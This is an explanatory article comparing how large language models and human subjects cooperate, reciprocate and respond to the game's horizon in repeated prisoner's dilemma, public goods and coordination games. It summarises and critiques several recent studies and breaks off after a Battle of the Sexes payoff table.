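# How LLMs and people differ in repeated social interactions, and why the differences matter

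## What is a repeated interaction, and why compare LLMs with people in one?

A repeated interaction is a series of encounters between the same parties, in which each can react to what the other did before. Colleagues, neighbours, trading partners and rival firms all interact this way. Someone who behaves badly in one encounter may suffer for it in a later one, and people in such relationships reciprocate, punish, forgive, and sometimes turn on each other when the relationship is about to end. Economists and psychologists study this behaviour with repeated games, in which the same players make the same kind of choice over several rounds, usually for money. In recent years, researchers have also had large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, play these games.

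An LLM continues a text one fragment at a time, drawing each fragment at random with probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing, so a game has to be described to it in words. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gives a typical set-up. For round 7, the prompt contains the rules and payoffs, a record of both players' moves in rounds 1 to 6, and a request for a choice, with neutral letters in place of the words "cooperate" and "defect". The model replies with a sentence or two that include one of the letters. The experimenter's software extracts the letter, calculates the points, adds the round to the record and sends the whole text again. Nothing inside the model changes between rounds, so any reaction to the partner has to come from the record in the prompt, and the same prompt can produce different moves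 on different runs. A human subject, by contrast, carries memories and habits from round to round and from one partner to the next.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Much of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The payoffs are T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector, where T > R > P > S. The numbers below come from *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), an experiment in which people played against a chatbot.

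| Points for a player who... | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | R = 30 | S = 0 |
| defects | T = 37 | P = 17 |

Defecting earns 37 instead of 30 if the partner cooperates, and 17 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two players who therefore both defect get 17 each, when they could have had 30 each by cooperating. In a single round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can also involve chance. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares people with LLMs in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, because an opponent could exploit any regular pattern.

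How much repetition changes the problem depends on whether the players know which round is last. If both know there will be exactly five rounds, each defects in round 5, because there are no later rounds for that choice to affect. Both can foresee this, so nothing they do in round 4 can change round 5, and each defects in round 4 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to round 1. Reasoning backward from a known last round in this way is called backward induction.

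With the payoffs above, a player makes a small gain of 7 points by starting to defect one round before the other. If the partner will cooperate to the end as long as the player does, defecting in round 5 brings the player's total to 157 points instead of 150. If the partner plans to defect in round 5, defecting from round 4 onwards brings 144 points, compared with 137 for waiting until round 5. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, until both players plan to defect from round 1.

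But the argument assumes that both players are sure what type of partner they face. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, describe a 1982 model by Kreps and colleagues in which players are unsure. In that model, some rounds of cooperation can be an equilibrium even though everyone knows when the game will end.

Players may also reason through only part of the full argument. Level-k models describe how many steps they take. A level-0 player does not reason about others, and a level-k player responds best to level k−1. If a level-0 player cooperates with a cooperator to the end, a level-1 player defects only in round 5 and a level-2 player defects from round 4. The usual illustration is the beauty contest, where everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players guess at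 random and average 50, so the level-1 answer is about 33 and the level-2 answer about 22, while the Nash equilibrium is 0. According to Affonso, human subjects typically guess around 37 in the first round, which is close to the level-1 answer and far from the equilibrium.

Backward induction has no starting point if players don't know which round will be the last. Experimenters create this uncertainty with a random draw after each round, which continues the game with probability δ, the continuation probability. At δ = 0.8, the expected number of rounds is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. The average length is the same as in the five-round game above, but cooperation can now be an equilibrium.

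### How likely must another round be?

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, the strategy that cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. A player who cooperates throughout earns R in every round, an expected total of R/(1 − δ) = 30 × 5 = 150 points. A player who defects at once earns T in that round and P in every later one, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ) = 37 + 68 = 105. Cooperation is the better reply when

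R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 7/20 = 0.35.

Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help, because the expected future is the same in every round the players reach. The threat behind the strategy is also credible, because once both sides have switched to permanent defection, neither gains by going back to cooperation alone. But permanent defection from the start is also an equilibrium at any value of δ, so a δ above 0.35 makes cooperation possible but does not ensure that players will try it.

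The calculation assumed that the player knows the partner's strategy, which is a strong assumption about a stranger. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of the experimental literature, describe a stricter test that allows for uncertainty about the partner's strategy. It considers only two strategies, grim trigger and always defecting, and assumes the partner is equally likely to follow either. At δ = 0.8 the expected totals are as follows.

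| Expected points for a player who... | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| plays grim trigger | 150 | 68 |
| always defects | 105 | 85 |

Averaging across each row gives 109 for grim trigger and 95 for always defecting, so cooperating is the safer choice as well as a possible equilibrium. Game theorists say in this case that cooperation is risk dominant. For general payoffs the condition is

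R/(1 − δ) + S + δP/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ) + P/(1 − δ).

The terms in δP cancel, and the rest rearranges to

δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S) = 24/37 ≈ 0.65.

Unlike the lower threshold, this one includes the sucker's payoff S, because only a player who doubts the partner has to worry about cooperating while the partner defects.

The same table also gives a break-even belief, the probability of a grim-trigger partner above which a player should cooperate. It is 17/62, or about 27 per cent, at δ = 0.8 and about 74 per cent at δ = 0.5. Cooperation is still an equilibrium at δ = 0.5, but only a player with a good deal of trust would start it. Dal Bó and Fréchette use the break-even belief as an index of how fragile cooperation is in a given game.

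### What people do in repeated games

People have to learn to follow these thresholds, and even then follow them only loosely. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the raw data of 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, most with random endings and the rest with single rounds. The data cover 2,415 subjects and about 157,000 choices. Two-thirds of the choices come from papers that Dal Bó or Fréchette co-wrote, but they report that the main results hold without those papers. Subjects in these experiments play a series of repeated games, usually with a new partner each time. The table gives Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates of the percentage of subjects who cooperate in round 1, based on a statistical fit to the pooled data. The estimates assume that the gain from defecting on a cooperator and the loss from cooperating alone are each half as large as the gain from mutual cooperation.

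| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49 | 55 | 62 |
| Seventh | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| Fifteenth | 20 | 50 | 81 |

Cooperation rises with δ in every row. Beginners cooperate only about 13 percentage points more in a game that will almost certainly go on than in one that will almost certainly stop, while people in their fifteenth game cooperate 61 points more. Anyone testing whether an LLM responds to δ "as people do" therefore has to decide which people to compare it with.

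Risk dominance, the stricter threshold, predicts cooperation better than the looser one, which requires only that cooperation be an equilibrium. By the fifteenth repeated game, 63 per cent of subjects cooperated in round 1 where cooperation was risk dominant, compared with 20 per cent where it was not. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games. Risk dominance does not guarantee cooperation, however. In some games where cooperation was risk dominant, most subjects still defected, and cooperation rates were high only where conditions were very favourable.

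Past experience affects whether people cooperate. Subjects whose previous partner had opened with cooperation were 12 percentage points more likely to open with it against the next. An unusually long previous game also raised cooperation a little. Within a game, most play fits one of three simple rules: always defect, grim trigger, or tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. The last two are forms of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating more when others have cooperated and less when they have not.

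When people know which round is the last, cooperation collapses as that round approaches. Embrey and colleagues had students play 20 or 30 repeated games of four or eight rounds. Across all versions, last-round cooperation fell from 8.0 per cent in the first fifteen games to 3.6 per cent in later ones, while first-round cooperation stayed near 51 per cent. The contrast was sharpest in eight-round games with a mild temptation to defect, where first-round cooperation rose from 80 to 88 per cent and last-round cooperation fell from 9 to 3 per cent. The students learned to cooperate conditionally up to some chosen round and defect from then on. The most common round for switching moved one round earlier with every ten games played. This is a form of backward induction, but the students learned it slowly from experience, and it was still far from complete after thirty games.

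Affonso puts final-round cooperation among people higher, at 10 to 20 per cent. In the earlier experiments that Embrey and colleagues re-analysed, the rate in the subjects' last game ranged from 0 to 27 per cent, and in most experiments it was below 13. Practice probably explains part of the difference. A model that cooperated in the last round 15 per cent of the time would be typical of people by Affonso's estimate, but more cooperative than the people in most of the re-analysed experiments.

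Longer games seem to produce more cooperation mainly because their length makes cooperation worth more. Another possible explanation is the limits of human reasoning, since a longer game has more steps to think through and more people may give up partway. Embrey and colleagues tested this by pairing a harsh payoff table with eight rounds and a mild one with four, so that the break-even belief was the same in both games. If the number of steps mattered in itself, the longer game should have produced more cooperation at the start. Instead, first-round cooperation stayed mostly between 40 and 60 per cent in both games, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Cooperation in a long game is therefore poor evidence of shallow reasoning, in a person or in a model.

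Cooperation also depends on whether people know when the game will end. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games with random endings to fixed-length controls with the same expected length, and people cooperated significantly more when the end was uncertain. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens, which the survey also covers, subjects chose one action in case the round was the last and another in case it was not. They defected more often when it was the last, and few cooperated then even if they knew their partner was cooperating. Much of what looks like kindness in a repeated game is therefore an attempt to get the partner to cooperate in the next round.

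A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each member decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each member gains by holding back. Affonso cites an average human contribution of about 38 per cent of the maximum. Contributions tend to fall over the rounds, and Dal Bó and Fréchette report that Lugovskyy and colleagues found a steeper drop from first round to last when players knew in advance when the game would end.

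Conditional cooperation could produce such a decline without anyone setting out to exploit the group. If each member gives slightly less than the others gave in the previous round, the average contribution keeps falling. The apparent goodwill may also have a less flattering explanation. Burton-Chellew and colleagues compared how subjects play with other people and with computers. According to Embrey and colleagues' summary, the comparison led them to conclude that misunderstanding how to maximise income explains much of this goodwill better than social preferences do. If that is right, an LLM that reproduces the human curve in a public goods game may be reproducing people's misunderstanding of the game.

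These averages hide large differences between people. In one experiment where subjects had to write down a full strategy (δ = 0.75, low temptation), 35 per cent chose grim trigger, 30 per cent tit-for-tat, 12 per cent always defecting and 8 per cent always cooperating. The differences also last, as someone who cooperated in the first round of a session was about 29 percentage points more likely to open later games with cooperation, after controlling for payoffs and past partners. But in games where cooperation can be an equilibrium, the survey found no robust link between cooperation and gender, patience, altruism, attitude to risk or personality. Intelligence may be an exception, since in one study with a high δ the groups with higher test scores learned to cooperate and the others did not.

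Individual variation, meaning the spread of behaviour between members of a population, is easy to confuse with randomness in one member's choices. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that the usual method of estimating strategies cannot by itself distinguish a population of different, consistent people from one in which everyone picks a strategy at random with the same probabilities. For human subjects, the persistence of first choices favours the first explanation. A single LLM run five hundred times is much closer to the second, and it could match the human average, or even the human mix of strategies, without anything like the individual variation among five hundred people.

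### Why the comparison matters

Wang and colleagues ask how LLMs and people behave alike and differently in repeated social interactions, a question they call critical "for both safety and scientific progress". They have in mind LLMs that deal with people directly, as assistants, customer-service agents, negotiators or companions, and LLMs that stand in for people in research. They say that knowing the limits of digital twins, improving behavioural alignment, and monitoring capabilities all depend on the answer. A single score for "human-likeness" would serve none of these purposes well. For example, a model might keep cooperating through a known last round, when nearly all experienced human subjects defect.

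A digital twin is an LLM set up to answer or act as a particular person, population or group of experimental subjects would. The cooperative last round is an error in a twin, because the researcher needs the twin to reproduce human play, including the slow learning, the collapse of cooperation at the end and the differences between people. A twin that plays better than people therefore fails as much as one that plays worse. Most importantly, a twin's behavior has to change as people's does when the experimenter changes δ or the payoffs, since researchers usually build twins to predict the effects of such changes.

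Behavioural alignment is agreement between how a model acts and how people expect, or want, it to act. By this standard, a model that keeps cooperating in the last round may be welcome. Few customers would ask for a negotiating agent that turns on them as soon as it has nothing more to gain from them, even if a person would do the same. But someone whose own agent keeps cooperating may object that this leaves it open to exploitation. Data on how people play cannot show which behaviour people want from a model. That requires evidence on what they expect of an artificial partner and how they respond to it, and their wishes may depend on whether the model is acting for them or for someone else.

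Monitoring is meant to find out what a model can do, and human performance is only a reference point. A model that cooperates in the last round may be unable to carry out backward induction, or it may be able to and still cooperate. To tell which is true, researchers need to test it under conditions that give it every reason to use the skill, such as an instruction to maximise its own points or an opponent with a pattern to exploit. The model's running estimate of what the other player will do next, called its opponent model, matters particularly because a system that forms better estimates than people do could use them to help a partner or to take advantage of one. Average performance that looks human is little reassurance if the model can do far more when the task calls for it.

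## Do LLMs cooperate over repeated rounds as people do?

Some LLMs cooperate more than people in repeated games, and some hardly cooperate at all. But a cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which a player cooperates, is hard to interpret alone. Over ten rounds, a player who follows tit-for-tat cooperates ten times with a partner who always cooperates and once with a partner who always defects, so the same strategy can produce a cooperation rate of 100 or 10 per cent. The rate also depends on whether the player knows when the game will end. Researchers therefore need to measure three things separately, because a model can resemble people in one and not in the others: the level of cooperation, the response to the partner (how much a player's choices depend on the partner's earlier moves) and the response to the horizon (how much they depend on the number of rounds left or the chance of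 another round).

### The level of cooperation

Early experiments partly supported the idea that LLMs are nicer than people. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They first tested the models on the rules and the history of play, and the models answered most questions with 80 to 100 per cent accuracy. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people had in earlier studies, and often did not retaliate if the opponent defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Llama 3 was much harsher and cooperated consistently only with an opponent that never defected.

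The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because the models played against random opponents, while people in ordinary experiments play with other people, whose future cooperation they can win or lose. A random opponent does not react to what the other player does, so defecting in every round earned the most points. The prompt told the models to get as many points as possible in the long run, and by that standard the generosity of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 was a mistake.

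Affonso collected far more data, testing 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The 51,906 trials contained 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games measure cooperation. They include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, and dilemmas about a shared resource, a shared restaurant bill and a crowded bar. Cooperation rates in these ten games ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models were much more alike in games that reward coordination, where the rates ranged from 62 to 85 per cent.

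The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices for seven of the 25 models. All seven knew that they would play ten rounds.

| | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
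| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso compares the models with a human cooperation rate of about 37 per cent, the mean from a meta-analysis of prisoner's dilemma experiments, and 14 of the 25 models exceed it. But the people in those experiments played a single round. Repetition can change the human rate considerably, as data from Montero-Porras and colleagues show. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses these data as its baseline. People who kept the same partner for 100 rounds cooperated in 56.1 per cent of their choices, and people whose partners changed cooperated in 28.5 per cent. Only six of Affonso's models exceed 56.1 per cent, two of them by less than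 a percentage point. This benchmark doesn't suit Affonso's games either, because the payoffs and the number of rounds differ. A fair comparison would require people to play the same ten games against the same opponents, and Affonso ran no human subjects.

The headline range also compares one of OpenAI's smallest models, GPT-5 Nano, with one of Anthropic's largest, Claude Opus 4.6, and the two faced different opponents. Nine models, most of them large, played only against fixed scripts such as "always cooperate" or tit-for-tat, with one trial for each combination of game and script. The other 16, most of them small, also played themselves and one another. As a result, Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for partners of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and 31 per cent for GPT-5 Nano's.

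Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time, some 30 points below Anthropic's larger models. Affonso takes this gap as a sign that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative, but differences in how the models' partners played could account for nearly half of it. After round 1, Haiku cooperated about 37 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 about 68. If Haiku had responded to cooperation and defection as it usually did, but met the mix of moves that Opus met, its rate would have been about 51 per cent. This estimate is rough, because a tit-for-tat partner cooperates more with a model that cooperates more. For GPT-5 Nano the same calculation gives about 2 per cent, so its partners do not explain its low rate.

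Changes between versions of a model are easier to interpret when size and opponents stay roughly the same. Among OpenAI's "Mini" models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5 (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3 (GPT-5 Mini). Among Google's "Flash" models, it rose from 8.3 per cent (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5 (2.5) and then 56.8 (3). Neither trend held across all of the developer's models. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 cooperated at rates of 23.0 and 48.4 per cent, and the rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 20 percentage points lower than for Gemini 3 Pro.

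A company that upgraded from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see the rate of defection rise from about 50 to 94 per cent, a drastic change for anyone who relied on the old behaviour. Affonso wrongly warns that the new model would defect "33 times more frequently". The factor of 33 comes from comparing the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, which is even smaller than GPT-5 Mini.

Affonso also describes the developer as the main predictor of how much a model cooperates. This fits Anthropic's larger models, which all have cooperation rates between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent. It fits OpenAI and Google poorly, since rates vary by about 50 percentage points among each company's models. The sample also has only one model from each of three of the seven developers.

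Giving models different personas does not necessarily make their behaviour vary much. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 personas, including selfish, cynical and vengeful ones, and gave them to four small open models. Each model played a conversational prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4.1 mini in 15-round games. Both sides cooperated in about 74 per cent of rounds, and two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3:3b, followed a policy of always cooperating in most of their games. Still, the prosocial and principled personas cooperated most consistently, and the analytical ones were more likely to exploit GPT-4.1 mini. The experiment had no human group, so it cannot show whether people vary in a similar way.

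### The response to the partner

Most of the models in Affonso's data cooperate conditionally. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner had defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. Many people also play this way, but others always defect or always cooperate, so Opus 4.6 resembles the most common kind of human player more than the full mix of human players.

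Other models respond much less to their partner's moves. GPT-5 Nano barely distinguished between cooperators and defectors. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2 per cent) than after cooperation (14.3 per cent), so a partner could do better against it by defecting. DeepSeek R1 was unusually lenient and cooperated after 22.8 per cent of defections. Affonso compares these rates between models and with standard strategies, but gives no matching human rates.

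Affonso uses the same figures to separate "strict reciprocators", such as Opus 4.6, from "grudge-holders", such as Gemini 3 Pro, and compares the second group to grim trigger. The evidence for this distinction is weak. Opus 4.6 cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181, giving forgiveness rates of 4.5 and 2.8 per cent. GPT-4.1 forgave 1.5 per cent of the time, which makes it a grudge-holder under Affonso's own threshold of 3 per cent, but the table lists it as a strict reciprocator.

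Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect in the round after a partner defects, so measuring forgiveness in that round cannot distinguish them. They differ once the partner has gone back to cooperating, when tit-for-tat cooperates again and grim trigger keeps defecting. Playing against an opponent that defects once and then cooperates for the rest of the game can therefore distinguish them. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 kept defecting against such an opponent, as grim trigger would.

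The end of the game can also distort the reciprocation rate. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in round 10, which lowers its rate even if it reciprocated every time before that. If its partners cooperated about equally often in every round, its overall rate of 77.5 per cent would be about 87 per cent for rounds 2 to 9, close to the rates of Anthropic's larger models. Part of its apparently weaker response to its partners is therefore a response to the game ending.

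Another problem is that a model's strategy can be hard to identify when it plays a copy of itself. Gao and Raffo ran five small open models in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, and their Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round. Its partner must have done the same, because it earned 300 points and mutual cooperation pays 3 points a round. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation would all produce this record, so telling them apart requires a partner that sometimes defects.

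### The response to the horizon

When people change partners after every round, they can't reward or punish a partner later, so reciprocity gives them no reason to cooperate. The human data in Gao and Raffo's comparison fit this explanation, as cooperation fell by half when partners changed.

None of the five models reproduced the fall in cooperation. Qwen stayed at 100 per cent, Falcon stayed above 87, and Gemma fell from 93 to 88, the largest decrease of the five. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one, and Microsoft's Phi Mini rose from 28 to 50 per cent. The prompt for fixed partners described the model as "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies" and disguised the two options as the colours blue and yellow, but the models still did not respond as people did.

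The experiment was small, however. Gao and Raffo ran each model once in each condition and applied no statistical tests, so another run might have given a different number for Phi. In the condition with changing partners, the model played an agent without memory and was told in the prompt that its opponent would change, instead of facing a real series of strangers. The human figures come from 92 subjects with fixed partners and 96 with changing ones. The results for Qwen, Falcon and Gemma are the most persuasive, because a drop as large as the one in people would be hard to miss even in one run.

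A more exact test varies δ, the probability of another round. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's experiment on how the prospect of future rounds affects cooperation, using six models from 2024 and early 2025. Their prompts told each model that it was an undergraduate taking part in a research project. The prompts gave the number of rounds in some games and δ in others. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices.

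| | One round, known | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3 | 9.2 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| All six models | 16.2 | 33.3 | 38.4 | 37.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 37.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 25.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 31.2 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 22.7 | 13.5 |
| o1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

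At δ = 0.75, the six models cooperated 37.8 per cent of the time on average, almost the same as people, at 37.6 per cent. That average combines models that nearly always cooperate with models that almost never do. Only GPT-4o was close to the human rate on its own, and it cooperated less at δ = 0.75 than at 0.5.

Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 should affect cooperation because it crosses two thresholds. With the payoffs the models played for (T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10), cooperation becomes an equilibrium at δ = 35/65, or about 0.54, and risk dominant at δ = 60/90, or about 0.67. People's cooperation rose by 10 points between the two values of δ. Claude 3.7's cooperation barely changed, Claude 3.5's was already at its maximum, and the other four models cooperated less when the game was expected to last longer.

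A game with δ = 0 is the same as a game of one known round, since in neither case can another round follow. People treated them alike, cooperating at 9.2 and 10.3 per cent. Claude 3.5 cooperated in every choice when the prompt mentioned a continuation probability of zero, and in 37.5 per cent when it mentioned a single round. The two Claude models account for about four-fifths of the LLMs' cooperation at δ = 0, and the other four models average 9.4 per cent, nearly the same as people. This breakdown, from Zheng and colleagues, supports a narrower conclusion than their suggestion that LLMs in general respond too strongly to wording about the future. Each model's figure for a single round rests on only 32 choices, so a modest difference between the two games, such as GPT-4o's, could be chance, but Claude 3.5's is too large to be chance.

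The models differed most clearly in how they responded to a known last round. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1 per cent of its 61 games in round 9 and in none of them in round 10, the last round. Opus 4.6's cooperation did not drop, going from 55.6 to 56.9 per cent, while that of Sonnet 4.5, another large Anthropic model, fell by almost half.

Affonso compares Opus 4.6's last-round cooperation rate of 57 per cent with 10 to 20 per cent for people. The difference is probably real, but these two numbers are a poor measure of it. Opus 4.6 rarely cooperates with a partner that has just defected, so its last-round rate depends heavily on how many partners are still cooperating. If 60 per cent of partners cooperated in round 9, Opus 4.6 would, behaving as usual, cooperate about 57 per cent of the time in round 10. Many human partners would already have started to defect by then,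 so the same behaviour would produce a much lower rate. A better measure is how often a player cooperates in the last round with a partner who is still cooperating. Reuben and Suetens found that few people do, whereas Opus 4.6 seems to do so most of the time.

Gemini 3 Pro comes closer to experienced people in the last round but differs from them in earlier rounds. Students who play many such games learn to defect earlier and earlier, whereas Gemini's cooperation held steady from round 8 to round 9 and then stopped completely in round 10. Affonso likens this to the model by Kreps and colleagues, in which a player builds a reputation for cooperating and then exploits it by defecting near the end. Before choosing, the Gemini 3 models often wrote about trust and reputation up to round 9 and about strategy and defection in round 10, which fits this account.

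Affonso suggests that cooperation is a goal in itself for Opus 4.6, because its written reasoning refers to fairness and mutual benefit even at the end of the game. But Affonso concedes that such models may just not apply backward induction to these choices, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

### Do reasoning models contribute less?

In 2025, two groups of researchers reported that reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before answering, cooperate less than ordinary LLMs. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) starts with a single-round public goods game in which the experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally among four players. Contributors get back only half of each point they put in, so a player earns the most by keeping everything.

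GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of 100 trials when it answered directly and in 33 per cent when it first worked through 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also lowered contributions sharply. An earlier human study found that people who decided quickly gave more than people who took their time, although researchers still dispute what that finding means.

Li and Shirado then compared pairs of models in the same game. Affonso's later data provide a check, because they include three pairs playing repeated games with a known end. The two sets of figures in the table are not directly comparable, because Affonso's combine results from ten games and many opponents.

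| Without and with reasoning | Source | Without (%) | With (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Li and Shirado | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | Li and Shirado | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Li and Shirado | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | Li and Shirado | 99 | 93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off and on | Affonso | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | Affonso | 28.5 | 26.5 |
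| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Affonso | 31.0 | 36.6 |

The large effects come from Li and Shirado's OpenAI and Google pairs. Claude 3.7's cooperation fell by only a few points, and in Affonso's repeated games thinking made almost no difference to Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, while DeepSeek's reasoning model was more cooperative than its non-reasoning model. Comparing a pair such as GPT-4o and o1 is an imperfect test, because the two models may differ in more than reasoning. The experiment with GPT-4o alone avoids that problem, but GPT-4o wrote the steps it then had to follow. In an example Li and Shirado give, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", and it is not surprising that contributions fell with an instruction like that.

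In a single round, a player who wants the most points should contribute less. Repeated play is a better test of whether reasoning does harm, because a selfish player can end up with fewer points. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds, told them only that future interactions were uncertain, and ran each combination 100 times. Groups made up only of GPT-4o kept contributing and earned 3,932 points on average, while groups made up only of o1 contributed about 20 per cent of the time and earned 740.

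In mixed groups, both models adjusted to their partners, which the averages do not show. In groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 models, GPT-4o began by contributing 95 per cent of the time and o1 20 per cent. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 more, until the group's overall contribution rate settled below 50 per cent. The o1 models earned more than the GPT-4o models in the same group, but groups with more o1 models earned less in total.

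In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in a longer game in which players could enforce cooperation. Groups of seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens, decided how many to contribute, and chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 that Gürerk and colleagues had found among people. The other three ordinary models averaged between 13.7 and 14.9 tokens, o1-preview 9.2 and o1-mini 5.4. Of o1-mini's contributions, 69 per cent were 5 tokens or fewer.

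OpenAI's o3-mini, however, contributed more on average as its reasoning setting went up, from 9.3 tokens on low to 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high. The figure for the high setting comes from a single run, as does the one for o1-preview, so the rise is only suggestive. Still, it is evidence against a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. The combined evidence supports the narrower claim that several reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025, especially OpenAI's o1 family, contributed much less than the ordinary models of the time.

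The same model's level of cooperation also varies a great deal between games. Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous model in this game, but its cooperation rate across Affonso's ten games was only 19.9 per cent. DeepSeek V3 cooperated in 3 of 100 single-round prisoner's dilemmas in Li and Shirado's experiment, but it contributed 14.3 of its 20 tokens in this game. Calling a model cooperative or selfish based on one game is therefore risky.

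Even where Llama 3.3 70B contributed as much as people did, it treated its partners differently. The people in Gürerk and colleagues' study gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while Llama gave 0.06. None of the nine models punished more often than it rewarded. A reward cost the giver one token and gave the receiver one, so the group's total stayed the same. A punishment cost the giver one token and took three from the receiver, which reduced the group's total but could make free-riding unprofitable. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could not test whether Llama's rewards would restrain a determined free-rider, because Llama's groups contained none.

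## Can LLMs coordinate with a partner by taking turns?

In a coordination game, both players want to make the same choice but have to settle on which one, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each player has a reason to betray the other. The Battle of the Sexes is a coordination game with a conflict of interest. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they face this choice every week, they can solve it fairly by taking turns. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, did not take turns even with a partner that alternated from the start. Newer models make matching choices more reliably, but it is unclear whether they take turns.

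### What taking turns is worth

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) uses a simple version of the game. If both players choose the same option, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, both get nothing. The table shows how many points different ways of playing earn over ten rounds when player 1 prefers football and player 2 prefers ballet.

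| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| They take turns | 85 | 85 |
| Player 1 insists on football, player 2 gives way | 100 | 70 |
| Player 1 insists, player 2 alternates | 50 | 35 |
| Both insist | 0 | 0 |
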